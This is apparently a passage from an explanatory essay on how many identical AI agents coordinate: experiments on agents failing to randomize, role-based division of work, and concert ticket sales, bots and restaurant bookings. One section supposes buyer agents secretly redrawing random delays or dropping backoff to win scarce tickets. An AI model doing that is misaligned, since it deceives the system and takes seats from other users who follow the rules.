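In their task, each agent in a group of four decided whether to participate, without seeing the others' choices. The prompt gave the group a target fraction q, which was 1/3, and asked it to keep the expected value of a loss as low as possible. If f is the fraction of agents that participate, the loss is

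(f − q)²

| Agents that participate | f | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.444 |

Suppose each agent participates with probability p, independently of the others. Then f has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/4. The expected loss is this variance plus the squared distance between the average and the target:

Expected loss = p(1 − p)/4 + (p − 1/3)²

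With p = 1/3, the second term disappears and the first is (1/3 × 2/3)/4 = 1/18, or about 0.056. Agents could do slightly better with p = 5/18, which lowers the loss to 0.053. If someone told one agent to participate and the other three not to, the loss would be 0.007.

If all four agents always make the same choice, each still participates a third of the time, but the correlation between them is 1. By the formula for correlated clients, the variance is then 1 + 3 = 4 times as large, so the expected loss rises to 0.222.

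The prompt did not ask the agents to choose randomly, but it usually included an identifier, a long code like those software uses to label users or records. Ezaki and colleagues ran 64 groups for each kind of identifier. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in that order.

| What each agent received | Agents that participated | Groups that were unanimous | Average loss |
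|---|---|---|---|
| Its own random identifier | 36%, 30% | 13%, 20% | 0.041, 0.047 |
| The same random identifier as the rest of its group | 36%, 32% | 91%, 88% | 0.211, 0.192 |
| Its own identifier, created in the same millisecond as the others | 95%, 93% | 78%, 73% | 0.385, 0.368 |
| Its own random number | 33%, 33% | 20%, 20% | 0.051, 0.051 |
| No identifier | 24%, 0% | 39%, 100% | 0.067, 0.111 |

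A simple threshold rule predicts most of the agents' choices. The agents behaved as if they read an identifier as a very large number, divided it by the largest possible value to get a fraction between 0 and 1, and participated if the fraction was below 1/3. In the base-16 notation used for these identifiers, one that begins with "38" gives a fraction of about 0.22, so the agent participates, while one that begins with "b4" gives about 0.71, so the agent stays out. The researchers inferred the rule from the agents' choices and do not claim to know what happens inside the models.

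The rule works when each agent has its own random identifier, because the software that created the identifiers has already made a random draw for each agent. When all four agents receive the same identifier, they reach the same answer. The average participation rate still looks right, so an operator who checked only that rate would miss the problem.

The identifiers created in the same millisecond were all different, but they all used UUIDv7, a format that begins with the time of creation. Any UUIDv7 identifier from September 2026 gives a fraction of about 1/157, far below the cutoff of 1/3, so nearly every agent participated. The agents shared a bias rather than a single random draw, and this bias accounted for more than 95% of the loss.

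To test this explanation, the researchers changed the creation date and used much lower targets. Under the threshold rule, an agent with an identifier from September 2026 should participate when the target is one in 145 but not when it is one in 170. Sol followed the rule in all 12 combinations of date and target. It participated in 95% of cases where the identifier's fraction was below the target and in 0.5% of the others. Agents told to act rarely could therefore nearly all act on one date and almost none on another. Gemini followed the rule less closely, and adding hyphens to the identifier made both models participate less.

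The rule also depended on the model and on the kind of identifier. GPT-5.4 mini tended to check whether the identifier was divisible by three, and GPT-6 Luna mixed both rules. When all the agents in a group shared an identifier, only 33% of Luna's groups were unanimous. When the agents in a group were numbered 1 to 4, Sol's agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, which neither rule explains.

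### Why telling agents to randomize is not enough

In a later test, Ezaki and colleagues told each agent to participate with probability 1/3, "at random and independently of the other agents". Among groups that shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% that would be expected from independent agents with the same participation rates. Without an identifier, Sol participated in only 3% of answers and Gemini in none, much like the models in Foster's task that always picked the more likely option.

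The instruction helped only partly, probably because it did not supply a random number. It specified the result, but the agents still had to produce it using only the shared prompt and their own sampling.

Giving each agent a private random number solved the problem. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna participated exactly when their number was below 1/3, although the prompt did not explain what the number was for. Ordinary code had already drawn a number independently for each agent, so the model only had to compare it with 1/3. In the earlier experiment with two servers, Haiku and Luna had made little use of unexplained random numbers. This may be because the server task did not state a probability to compare the number with, while the participation task gave a target of 1/3.

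The identifier's label also affected the results. When the researchers described the shared identifier as belonging to a record rather than to the agent, 59% of Sol's groups were unanimous, compared with about 90% otherwise, and Gemini mostly stopped participating. When agents saw both their own identifier and a shared record identifier, they relied mainly on their own, and the loss stayed low.

These were single decisions by groups of four, mostly with one prompt wording, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in real products. But agents at work receive shared or time-based identifiers, such as the GitHub issue numbers and Slack message timestamps described in public documentation.

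### Roles and surroundings instead of random numbers

Identical machines can act differently only if they use randomness or receive different inputs. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a difference in inputs can be enough. Two copies of a model had to collect eight colored balls, or complete similar tasks, within ten steps. They chose simultaneously and could not communicate, and if both chose the same ball, neither got it.

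All the agents used a reasoning method that Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene. Each agent decides from the situation whether the team needs to split up or work on the same target. It then works out a division of the work that its partner can also work out, and takes the part for its own role. For example, both agents might sort the balls by color name, with the leader starting at the top of the list and the follower at the bottom. The table shows how often the agents collected everything at three sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model's output more random.

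| How the prompts told the two agents apart | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They did not | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| As A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| As Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A label distinguishing the two agents was enough only when they also used the reasoning method. Without it, agents labeled Leader and Follower never completed the ball task at temperature 0. They chose the same ball, failed, and then changed their choices in the same way. Agents that tried to predict their partner's choice and pick something else did less well than those using Theory of Scene, succeeding in 73% of attempts at temperature 0.7 compared with 99%. After the first step, their predictions were right only about 30% of the time.

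Theory of Scene worked with up to five agents in this kind of task. In a separate game, where larger groups shared a renewable resource, it outlasted the other methods but became less reliable as the group grew. Someone also has to assign the roles, which is easy for one company's team of agents and much harder for thousands of agents that belong to different customers. Fixed roles can also be unfair, a problem the ALOHA engineers recognized when they rejected fixed waits.

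Random numbers can give agents temporary roles. In a method by Patil and colleagues, agents show one another random numbers and use them to rank themselves. Each agent draws a new number at every step, so no agent stays first. In a combat game, the researchers replaced this ranking with ordinary random noise inside the network, which made the agents vary but did not assign them roles, and the team won no games.

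Agents sometimes make different choices without randomizing because their surroundings differ, and adding randomness can then make them do worse. Wang had 12 agents travel in opposite directions along three lanes. Two agents that met head-on often saw different neighbors and therefore made different moves. Without a die, Claude Opus 5.5 agents got past each other in the same round in about half of these encounters, and GPT-6.2 Astra agents in about a fifth. When Astra could roll a die, it did as well as Opus. Opus, whose answers already varied, did slightly worse with a die, and its lanes took longer to settle.

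### Temperature and mixed models as substitutes

Raising the temperature makes a model's most likely choice less dominant, but that choice remains the most likely. Take the agents that request the seven o'clock table with a probability of 99%, and suppose the other 1% goes to a single alternative. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the 99% to about 91%, so roughly 9,100 of 10,000 agents would still request the same table. At very high temperatures, the two options approach an even split, which is wrong if they differ in capacity.

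Foster's results are consistent with this. With reasoning turned off, none of the three models with downloadable weights matched the required probabilities at any temperature. Gemma 4 chose the more likely option in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. At the highest temperatures, the models also began to give unusable answers, which Qwen3.8 did about 15% of the time at a temperature of 1.5.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* tested open-ended questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded players for giving a different answer from their partner. Copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Higher temperatures reduced agreement, but even at the extreme settings models agreed more often than people did. Having the model list many valid answers and then choose one at random also reduced agreement.

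There is also a limit that no temperature can overcome. If two agents choose independently among eight balls with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight, and more often if they have any favorites. To finish in four steps, they would have to avoid a collision with eight, six, four and two balls left. The chance of that is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%

Even perfect random numbers drawn in code can't guarantee that every agent gets a different option. For that, the agents also need roles, communication or another attempt after a collision.

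Nobody has yet fully tested the effect of temperature. Foster varied it only when models answered immediately, and Ezaki and colleagues left it at the providers' defaults. The best evidence for models that reason before answering comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose identical agents still failed in almost nine out of ten attempts at a temperature of 1.

Mixing models from different companies also has limited effects. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of the same model did, but more often than people did. When Yuan and colleagues paired their main model with a different one in tasks where agents had to split up, the success rate of agents using an ordinary reasoning method rose from 41% to between 51% and 53%. Agents using Theory of Scene succeeded at least 98% of the time with the same partners.

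Models from different companies can also share a rule. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and Gemini models the same identifiers at targets from 1/5 to 1/3, their answers matched in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with about 53% expected from independent choices. Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which followed different rules, matched in only about 60%. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined several models, so the effect on such groups is unknown. Even if two models had completely different favorites, their agents would still form two crowds.

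### Draw the number in code

The evidence supports having ordinary code draw a random number separately for each agent, with the developer specifying how to use it. Code can impose a random waiting time without involving the model, as the schedulers in Claude Code and OpenClaw already do. It can also choose among equally suitable servers. Wang points out that if a model only compares a random number with a known probability, one line of code could do the same thing.

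If the choice requires judgment, the model can list the acceptable options and code can pick one at random. If the model must make the final choice, the prompt should contain a random number and an exact rule, such as "use server B if the number is below 0.25". An optional randomization tool is less reliable, since Gemma rarely used one when a large prize was at stake. Someone who knows the capacity of each option should set the probabilities.

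Generating the number separately for each agent is the easiest step to get wrong. Code that computes the number from a shared record or a creation time would fail in the same way as the shared and time-based identifiers, and so would a random number generator that starts from the same seed, or initial value, in every copy. Developers can check for this by running several agents on the same real inputs and measuring whether they agree more often than they would if they chose independently.

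## Ticket sales and reservations

A daily briefing loses little if an agent prepares it at 9:14 instead of 9:00. When tickets for a popular concert go on sale, however, a few seconds can decide whether a buyer gets one, so the random delay that would protect the seller's servers harms the buyer who accepts it.

### The Taylor Swift presale of November 2022

On 15 November 2022, the ticket seller Ticketmaster opened a presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour and was overwhelmed. It used a system called Verified Fan, in which people register before the sale and Ticketmaster tries to exclude professional resellers and bots (programs that buy tickets automatically). For the most popular tours, a lottery then decides which of the remaining fans receive an access code and which go on a waiting list.

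Ticketmaster said in a statement about the sale that more than 3.5 million people had registered and about 1.5 million had received codes. In earlier sales, about 40% of invited fans had bought tickets, usually three each. At that rate, 1.5 million codes would result in sales of 1.8 million tickets, and the company sold just over 2 million that day. The number of invitations was therefore reasonable for the number of seats.

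Ticketmaster counted 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak and more than 2,000 for every invited fan. It blamed bots and fans without codes. Those fans could not enter the queue, but the site still had to handle their requests. Ticketmaster slowed some sales and postponed others. It estimated that about 15% of interactions with the site had problems. Some fans lost tickets already in their carts because the site failed to validate their codes.

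Three months later, the parent company gave a more specific explanation. In its answers to American senators, *Written Questions for the Record from Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2023), Live Nation said the main cause was an attack on the servers that handled the access codes. Engineers needed a few hours to stop it while the sale went on. Live Nation's president, Joe Berchtold, told the senators that bot traffic was three times the previous record, and that bots had never attacked these servers in 400 earlier Verified Fan sales. The news site The Record, which quotes this testimony, also reports that 14 million fans and more than 3 billion bots tried to reach the site. The 3 billion must be requests from bots, since the site received only 3.5 billion requests in all and one bot can send thousands.

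All these numbers come from the company that ran the sale, and it had an interest in blaming outsiders. It has not published the number of requests per second or the share that were retries. People and bots probably reloaded pages that failed, so a retry storm may have added to the load, but there isn't enough public information to tell whether it did.

Live Nation conceded that fewer fans would have had problems if it had staggered the sales. For Beyoncé's next tour, it registered fans in separate groups of cities. Staggering spreads the load as jitter does, except that the seller sets the times. Opening the Boston sale earlier does little harm to fans who want to see a show in Chicago, because the two groups mostly want different seats.

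### Bots in more recent sales

Bots disrupted at least three sales in October 2026, in three different ways. The singer Raye had asked fans to register for a concert at the Royal Albert Hall in London. kmfm's *Raye says Royal Albert Hall gig sign-up was 'overwhelmed' by ticket touts*, a Sky News report, reports 1.8 million sign-ups for 5,000 seats, or 360 per seat. Raye dropped the presale, and her team searched the list by hand for people who seemed to be real fans.

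Later that month, the country singer Garth Brooks added a third show in Kansas City. According to Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026), more than 90,000 users joined the queue when the ticket company AXS opened the sale on 23 October. Bots reportedly held seats across the floor and the lower part of the arena, so fans could not buy them. AXS and the venue stopped the sale, and Brooks canceled the show, although some people already had tickets. 102.1 The Bull's *Garth Brooks Explains Why His Show Was Canceled* (2026) quotes him as saying the bot problem had been getting worse throughout the tour.

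Five days after that sale, Sam Fender's presale for his home city of Newcastle failed. Hypebot says suspicious traffic caused technical errors at the ticket company Gigantic, which halted the sale. The presales for his other cities did not seem to have the same trouble, according to *Sam Fender Pre-Sale Delayed After 'Sophisticated Bot Attack'* (Lind, 2026).

Only the Newcastle case clearly resembles an overloaded server. Jitter would not have prevented the problems in the Kansas City and London sales. In Kansas City, the reported damage came from programs that occupied seats, which they could have done with evenly spaced requests. In London, the fake registrations could have arrived at any time before the deadline.

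The estimates of how many users were bots deserve some caution. Sky News reports that most of Raye's sign-ups were bots, while Raye mentioned hundreds of thousands of fake registrations, which could be well under half. The claim that most of the Kansas City queue was fake comes from Brooks's team. Cowboy State Daily's *Bot Attack Crashes First Day Of Cheyenne Frontier Days Concert Ticket Sales* (2025) describes a similar case from the year before, in which AXS found about 270,000 users in a queue and the festival's chief executive thought most were obviously bots. He may well have been right, but artists and organizers would also rather blame bots than a weak ticketing system.

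Raye said the touts had used AI bots, but neither her statement nor the other reports explain what the AI did, and an ordinary script can fill in a registration form. These cases involve professional resellers, so they provide little evidence about AI agents that buy a ticket or two for their own users.

### Why no buyer wants to wait

*Levels of Agentic Coordination* (Chopra, 2025) describes a hypothetical in which two million ordinary users' agents all check Ticketmaster for Taylor Swift tickets at 10:00 and the site crashes within a minute. The 2022 presale makes such a crash easy to believe. Chopra proposes that agents signal their plans to one another, so that some can switch from a crowded Friday to a quieter Tuesday. That could work if some dates are quieter, but if every date has many more buyers than seats, knowing the others' plans gives no agent a reason to let them go first.

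Suppose 1,000 seats go on sale at 10:00, first come, first served, and 100,000 buyers each send an agent to get one. If all the agents act at once, the server receives 100,000 requests in the first second. If each agent waits a random time of up to a minute, the server receives about 1,667 requests a second. Each buyer has a 1% chance of a seat in both cases, so the buyers as a group lose nothing by waiting, and the site is much less likely to crash. But each buyer's chance depends on whether the other buyers' agents also wait.

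| | All the others wait a random time | All the others act at once |
|---|---|---|
| This buyer waits a random time | 1% | Almost 0% |
| This buyer acts at once | Almost 100% | 1% |

Acting at once is better in both columns. If just 1,000 of the 100,000 buyers skip the delay, they take every seat and the other 99,000 get nothing. The random delay for British car chargers, by contrast, still does some good when a few owners cancel it.

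Cheating would be hard to detect. Even if everyone waits, the seats are gone after about 0.6 seconds, so only buyers with a very short delay succeed. An agent could redraw its random delay until it got a short one, and a single purchase would not reveal that it had done so.

Exponential backoff creates the same temptation. Say the site is overloaded for ten seconds and answers one request in 50, chosen at random. An agent that backs off, with waits of one, two and four seconds, makes four attempts in that time, so its chance of getting through is

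1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8%

An agent that tries ten times a second makes 100 attempts, and its chance is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If every agent does this, the site receives 25 times as many requests but can't answer any more of them, so it answers one in 1,250. Each agent's chance falls back to about 8%, but an agent that returned to polite backoff alone would have a chance of only about 0.3%.

The internet has had a milder version of this problem for decades. Much of its traffic uses TCP, a protocol under which the sender speeds up gradually and slows down sharply when data is lost, since losses usually mean that a link is full. A program that didn't slow down would get the capacity that others gave up, much as an Ethernet station could by not lengthening its waits. But the operating system normally handles TCP, and most people have no reason to tamper with it. Cheating would make a download finish somewhat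 sooner, but honest users would still get their files, whereas in a ticket sale they may get no ticket.

Some programs get more capacity without breaking TCP's rules by opening several connections. A busy link tends to divide its capacity roughly equally among connections, so a program with ten gets about ten times as much as a program with one, even though each connection slows down as it should. Ticket buyers can do something similar by using several accounts.

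A company that runs agents for millions of people could impose a random delay on all of them, as Claude Code does for scheduled tasks. But in ticket sales, its customers would lose out to those of any competitor that didn't. A law could require every provider to add a delay, as it does for car chargers, but resellers already ignore the law on bots, and many operate from abroad. It is more practical for the ticket seller to do the randomizing.

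### Random order chosen by the seller

In a lottery, the seller accepts entries over a long period and then draws the winners. If the 100,000 buyers have 24 hours to enter, the server receives an average of little more than one entry a second. The first entry has the same chance as the last, so agents can add as much jitter as the entry period allows without reducing their users' chances. Winners need perhaps a day to pay, because a short deadline would cause another thundering herd.

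A randomized waiting room does the same for a sale that has to start at a fixed time. Buyers enter the room during, say, the half hour before 10:00. At 10:00 the seller's software puts everyone present in a random order and admits them at a rate the shop can handle. Each buyer has a 1% chance, as if they had all agreed to wait a random time, but nobody can skip the wait. If people arrive evenly over the half hour, about 56 enter the room per second. Many will arrive at the last minute, but the waiting page can be very simple, so it takes far less computing power than choosing seats and paying.

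Ticketmaster's waiting room opens up to 30 minutes before a sale, according to a notice on Garth Brooks's website. Brooks urged fans in Denver to sign in early because this helps Ticketmaster recognize and block bots. The early opening therefore gives Ticketmaster time to check who is waiting, however it orders the queue.

The Taylor Swift presale failed even though it included a lottery. The lottery decided only who received a code, and people with codes still had to compete for tickets, so they had a strong incentive to arrive when the sale opened and to retry after errors. A lottery for the tickets themselves would have removed that incentive. People without codes could not buy tickets, but nothing prevented them from sending requests. The seller has to reject this unwanted traffic before it reaches critical servers, such as the ones that check codes.

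No method of allocating tickets creates more seats. Ticketmaster estimated from its traffic that Swift would have had to play over 900 stadium shows to satisfy demand, almost 20 times as many as she had planned. That estimate is consistent with 14 million visitors each wanting three tickets. Many visitors may only have been curious, but even if demand had been far lower, most fans would have gone without tickets. A lottery would spare fans the race to buy, but most would be just as disappointed.

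### From speed to the number of accounts

When speed no longer matters, a buyer can improve their odds by entering more than once. In a waiting room with 100,000 entries for 1,000 seats, one account has a 1% chance of getting a seat, while a buyer with 100 accounts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Resellers can buy tools for using many accounts in the same sale. 404 Media's *Ticketmaster Crashes During Olivia Rodrigo Presale Here's Why* describes web browsers made for ticket brokers, in which each tab can use a different Ticketmaster account. One of them, Private Tabs, costs $500 a month and advertises a manager for more than 100 accounts in a waiting room. It also works with hardware that adds 512 phone numbers. With one account per number, the browser costs about a dollar per account per month, excluding the price of the hardware and the numbers, and a broker can use the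 same accounts in many sales.

How many fake accounts will resellers create? Suppose that resellers make a profit of $200 on each ticket, before the cost of accounts, and that the seller can't tell their accounts from real ones. With N entries for 1,000 seats, each entry is worth 1,000 × $200/N on average. Competing resellers will keep adding accounts until that value falls to the cost of one more account:

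N = 1,000 × $200 / cost per account

The table applies this to a lottery that 100,000 real fans enter once each.

| Cost of a fake account | Total entries | Fake entries | Seats that go to fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2,000,000 | 1,900,000 | 50 |
| $0.50 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 250 |
| $1.00 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 500 |
| $2.00 | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Real resellers won't follow the formula exactly, but it explains why a lottery without identity checks can be worse for fans than it looks. It also accounts for numbers like Raye's, since registration was presumably almost free and a seat at a sold-out show by a famous singer is valuable.

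Sellers can try to make usable accounts harder to get by asking for a phone number, checking an account's past behavior, or requiring proof of identity. Live Nation says that Ticketmaster compares credit cards and other data to find linked accounts. For some events it also delays ticket delivery, to give itself time to find buyers who exceeded the ticket limit and cancel their orders. The delay hardly affects buyers who plan to attend.

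Verified Fan seems to reduce resale. Live Nation says that when it is the only way to buy, less than 5% of tickets appear on resale sites, compared with 20% to 30% for a popular show without it. The company says protection from bots may explain the difference, but artists choose whether to use the system, and those who do may also restrict resale in other ways. Brokers have responded by recruiting people to register as fans on their behalf. Live Nation believes few people are recruited this way, which is plausible because paying a real person costs much more than creating an account with software.

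The formula also includes the profit per ticket. If tickets can only be resold at their original price, resellers make no profit and have no reason to create fake accounts. Live Nation considers this kind of measure more effective than fighting bots directly, and wants artists to have a legal right to set the terms of resale. It has a commercial interest in such limits, because its rivals depend more heavily on professional resellers. The economic argument still holds, although strict limits can also leave fans who fall ill unable to sell their tickets.

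The main American law on ticket bots is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, which forbids circumventing the security measures of online ticket sellers. In early 2023, Senator Alex Padilla pointed out that the authorities had announced only one enforcement action since Congress passed it. Live Nation replied that it had reported bots to the Federal Trade Commission several times, but that American legal procedures rarely reach bot farms, most of which are abroad. The act does not let ticket companies sue under it. Live Nation wants that right, and has won injunctions against some bot operators under other laws.

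### Agents that buy for ordinary customers

Ticket companies have been connecting their shops to AI assistants while also fighting bots. A ticketing consultant's blog post, *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)* (Chambers, 2026), lists the announcements.

| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | SeatGeek joins Google's AI search |
| December 2025 | StubHub launches an app in ChatGPT |
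| March 2026 | SeatGeek launches in ChatGPT |
| April 2026 | StubHub launches on Claude |
| August 2026 | Ticketmaster adds event search to Gemini |

Most of these connections are meant to help people find events. Chambers also describes an agent that would go further and choose the seats, fill the basket and pay. It is less clear what sellers will allow such an agent to do when a big sale opens, such as whether it may hold a place in a waiting room while its user sleeps.

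According to Hypebot's summary, the BOTS Act targets the evasion of security measures rather than automation as such. An agent that bought one ticket for its user within the seller's rules would apparently be legal, but it might not be if it solved a puzzle meant to keep programs out. In practice, the seller's software screens purchases before any legal question comes up. Live Nation says its systems look for behavior previously associated with bots, and it keeps the details secret so that bot makers can't adapt. An honest agent that logs in at exactly 10:00 and repeats its request every second might well look like a reseller's bot, and its user might never learn why the purchase failed.

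Scalpers' bots increase demand in a ticket sale by adding accounts and requests that would not otherwise exist. If each ordinary fan sends one agent instead of visiting the website, the number of people who want seats stays about the same, but the requests may arrive closer together. Differences in attention and reaction time might spread people who click at 10:00 over several seconds, while scheduled programs can all start within a fraction of a second. Agents can also keep checking for returned tickets all week.

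These agents would probably lose a race for tickets to scalpers, because a language model usually takes seconds to read a page and decide what to do, whereas a script written for one ticket shop can act in milliseconds. Users of slow agents would therefore benefit from a lottery or a randomized waiting room, where a ten-second response is fast enough.

These are inferences from how the systems work. No one seems to have published measurements of how many ordinary buyers use agents in high-demand sales, how closely those agents' requests coincide, or how often they succeed. Sellers are well placed to measure this, since requests through an official connection to ChatGPT or Claude should be easy to identify. They could compare when those requests arrive with when people arrive, and publish the results separately from their counts of suspected bots.

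### Agents that want the same table

For restaurants, flights and appointments, which option agents choose matters more than when they act. A sold-out concert has no substitute, but people who want dinner on Saturday usually have many acceptable options. Crowding occurs if their agents all prefer the same one.

Studies of shopping agents give some reason to expect this. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI models shop in a mock online store in 2025, and varied the products' prices, ratings and positions on the page. In some product categories, a model's purchases concentrated on a few items. Models differed in which products and page positions they favored. If all of a shop's customers used one model, demand could therefore shift when that model changed or when the shop rearranged its page.

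Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from 2025, is a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with agents that represent businesses such as restaurants. The customers' agents favored the first offer they received so strongly that a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would have the same reason to rush as ticket buyers and would not want to add jitter to their replies.

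Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither measured bookings by real customers. Their results fit the finding in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that copies of a model often give the same answer even when they would benefit from giving different ones. Concentrated purchases do no harm if the product is plentiful, as with a kettle that a shop can restock, but a restaurant can't add tables for seven o'clock when too many agents choose it.

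Suppose 500 agents each want a table at seven, and the city has 50 equally good restaurants with ten free tables each, which is exactly enough. If every agent picks a restaurant at random, some restaurants get more than ten requests and others fewer, and about 60 agents have to try again. If half the agents pick the first restaurant on a popular list and the rest choose at random among the other 49, about 240 have to try again, nearly all of them at the first restaurant. If those 240 all try the second restaurant on the list next, nearly all of them will fail again.

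Letting ordinary code pick among the restaurants that suit each user would change these numbers, but adding random delays would not. Spreading out helps each user as well as the group, because an agent that asks for a table at the crowded restaurant has a 4% chance of getting one, while an agent that chooses any other restaurant will almost certainly succeed. Unlike ticket buyers who agree to wait, agents that spread out over equally good restaurants give up nothing.

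The method is unsuitable when some people, such as clinic patients who need urgent care, have a stronger claim than others. It also fails if agents reserve several options and then cancel all but one. They would make a half-empty restaurant look full, like the bots that reportedly held seats in Kansas City. A deposit for each reservation would discourage this, just as a higher cost per account discourages fake entries in a lottery.

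For flights, the most likely problem is the number of searches. Airlines and travel companies track the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches per booking. A person may search five times before buying a ticket. An agent can try every combination of three airports, seven departure dates and seven return dates, which takes 147 searches for one sale. If a million travelers switched to such agents, airlines would have to answer 147 million searches instead of 5 million to sell the same number of seats. The problem would be much the same even if the agents searched at different times and chose different flights. Airlines could store recent prices, limit free searches or charge for searches. They would also need to count agents' searches separately from those of people and price-comparison sites, which no public figures seem to do.
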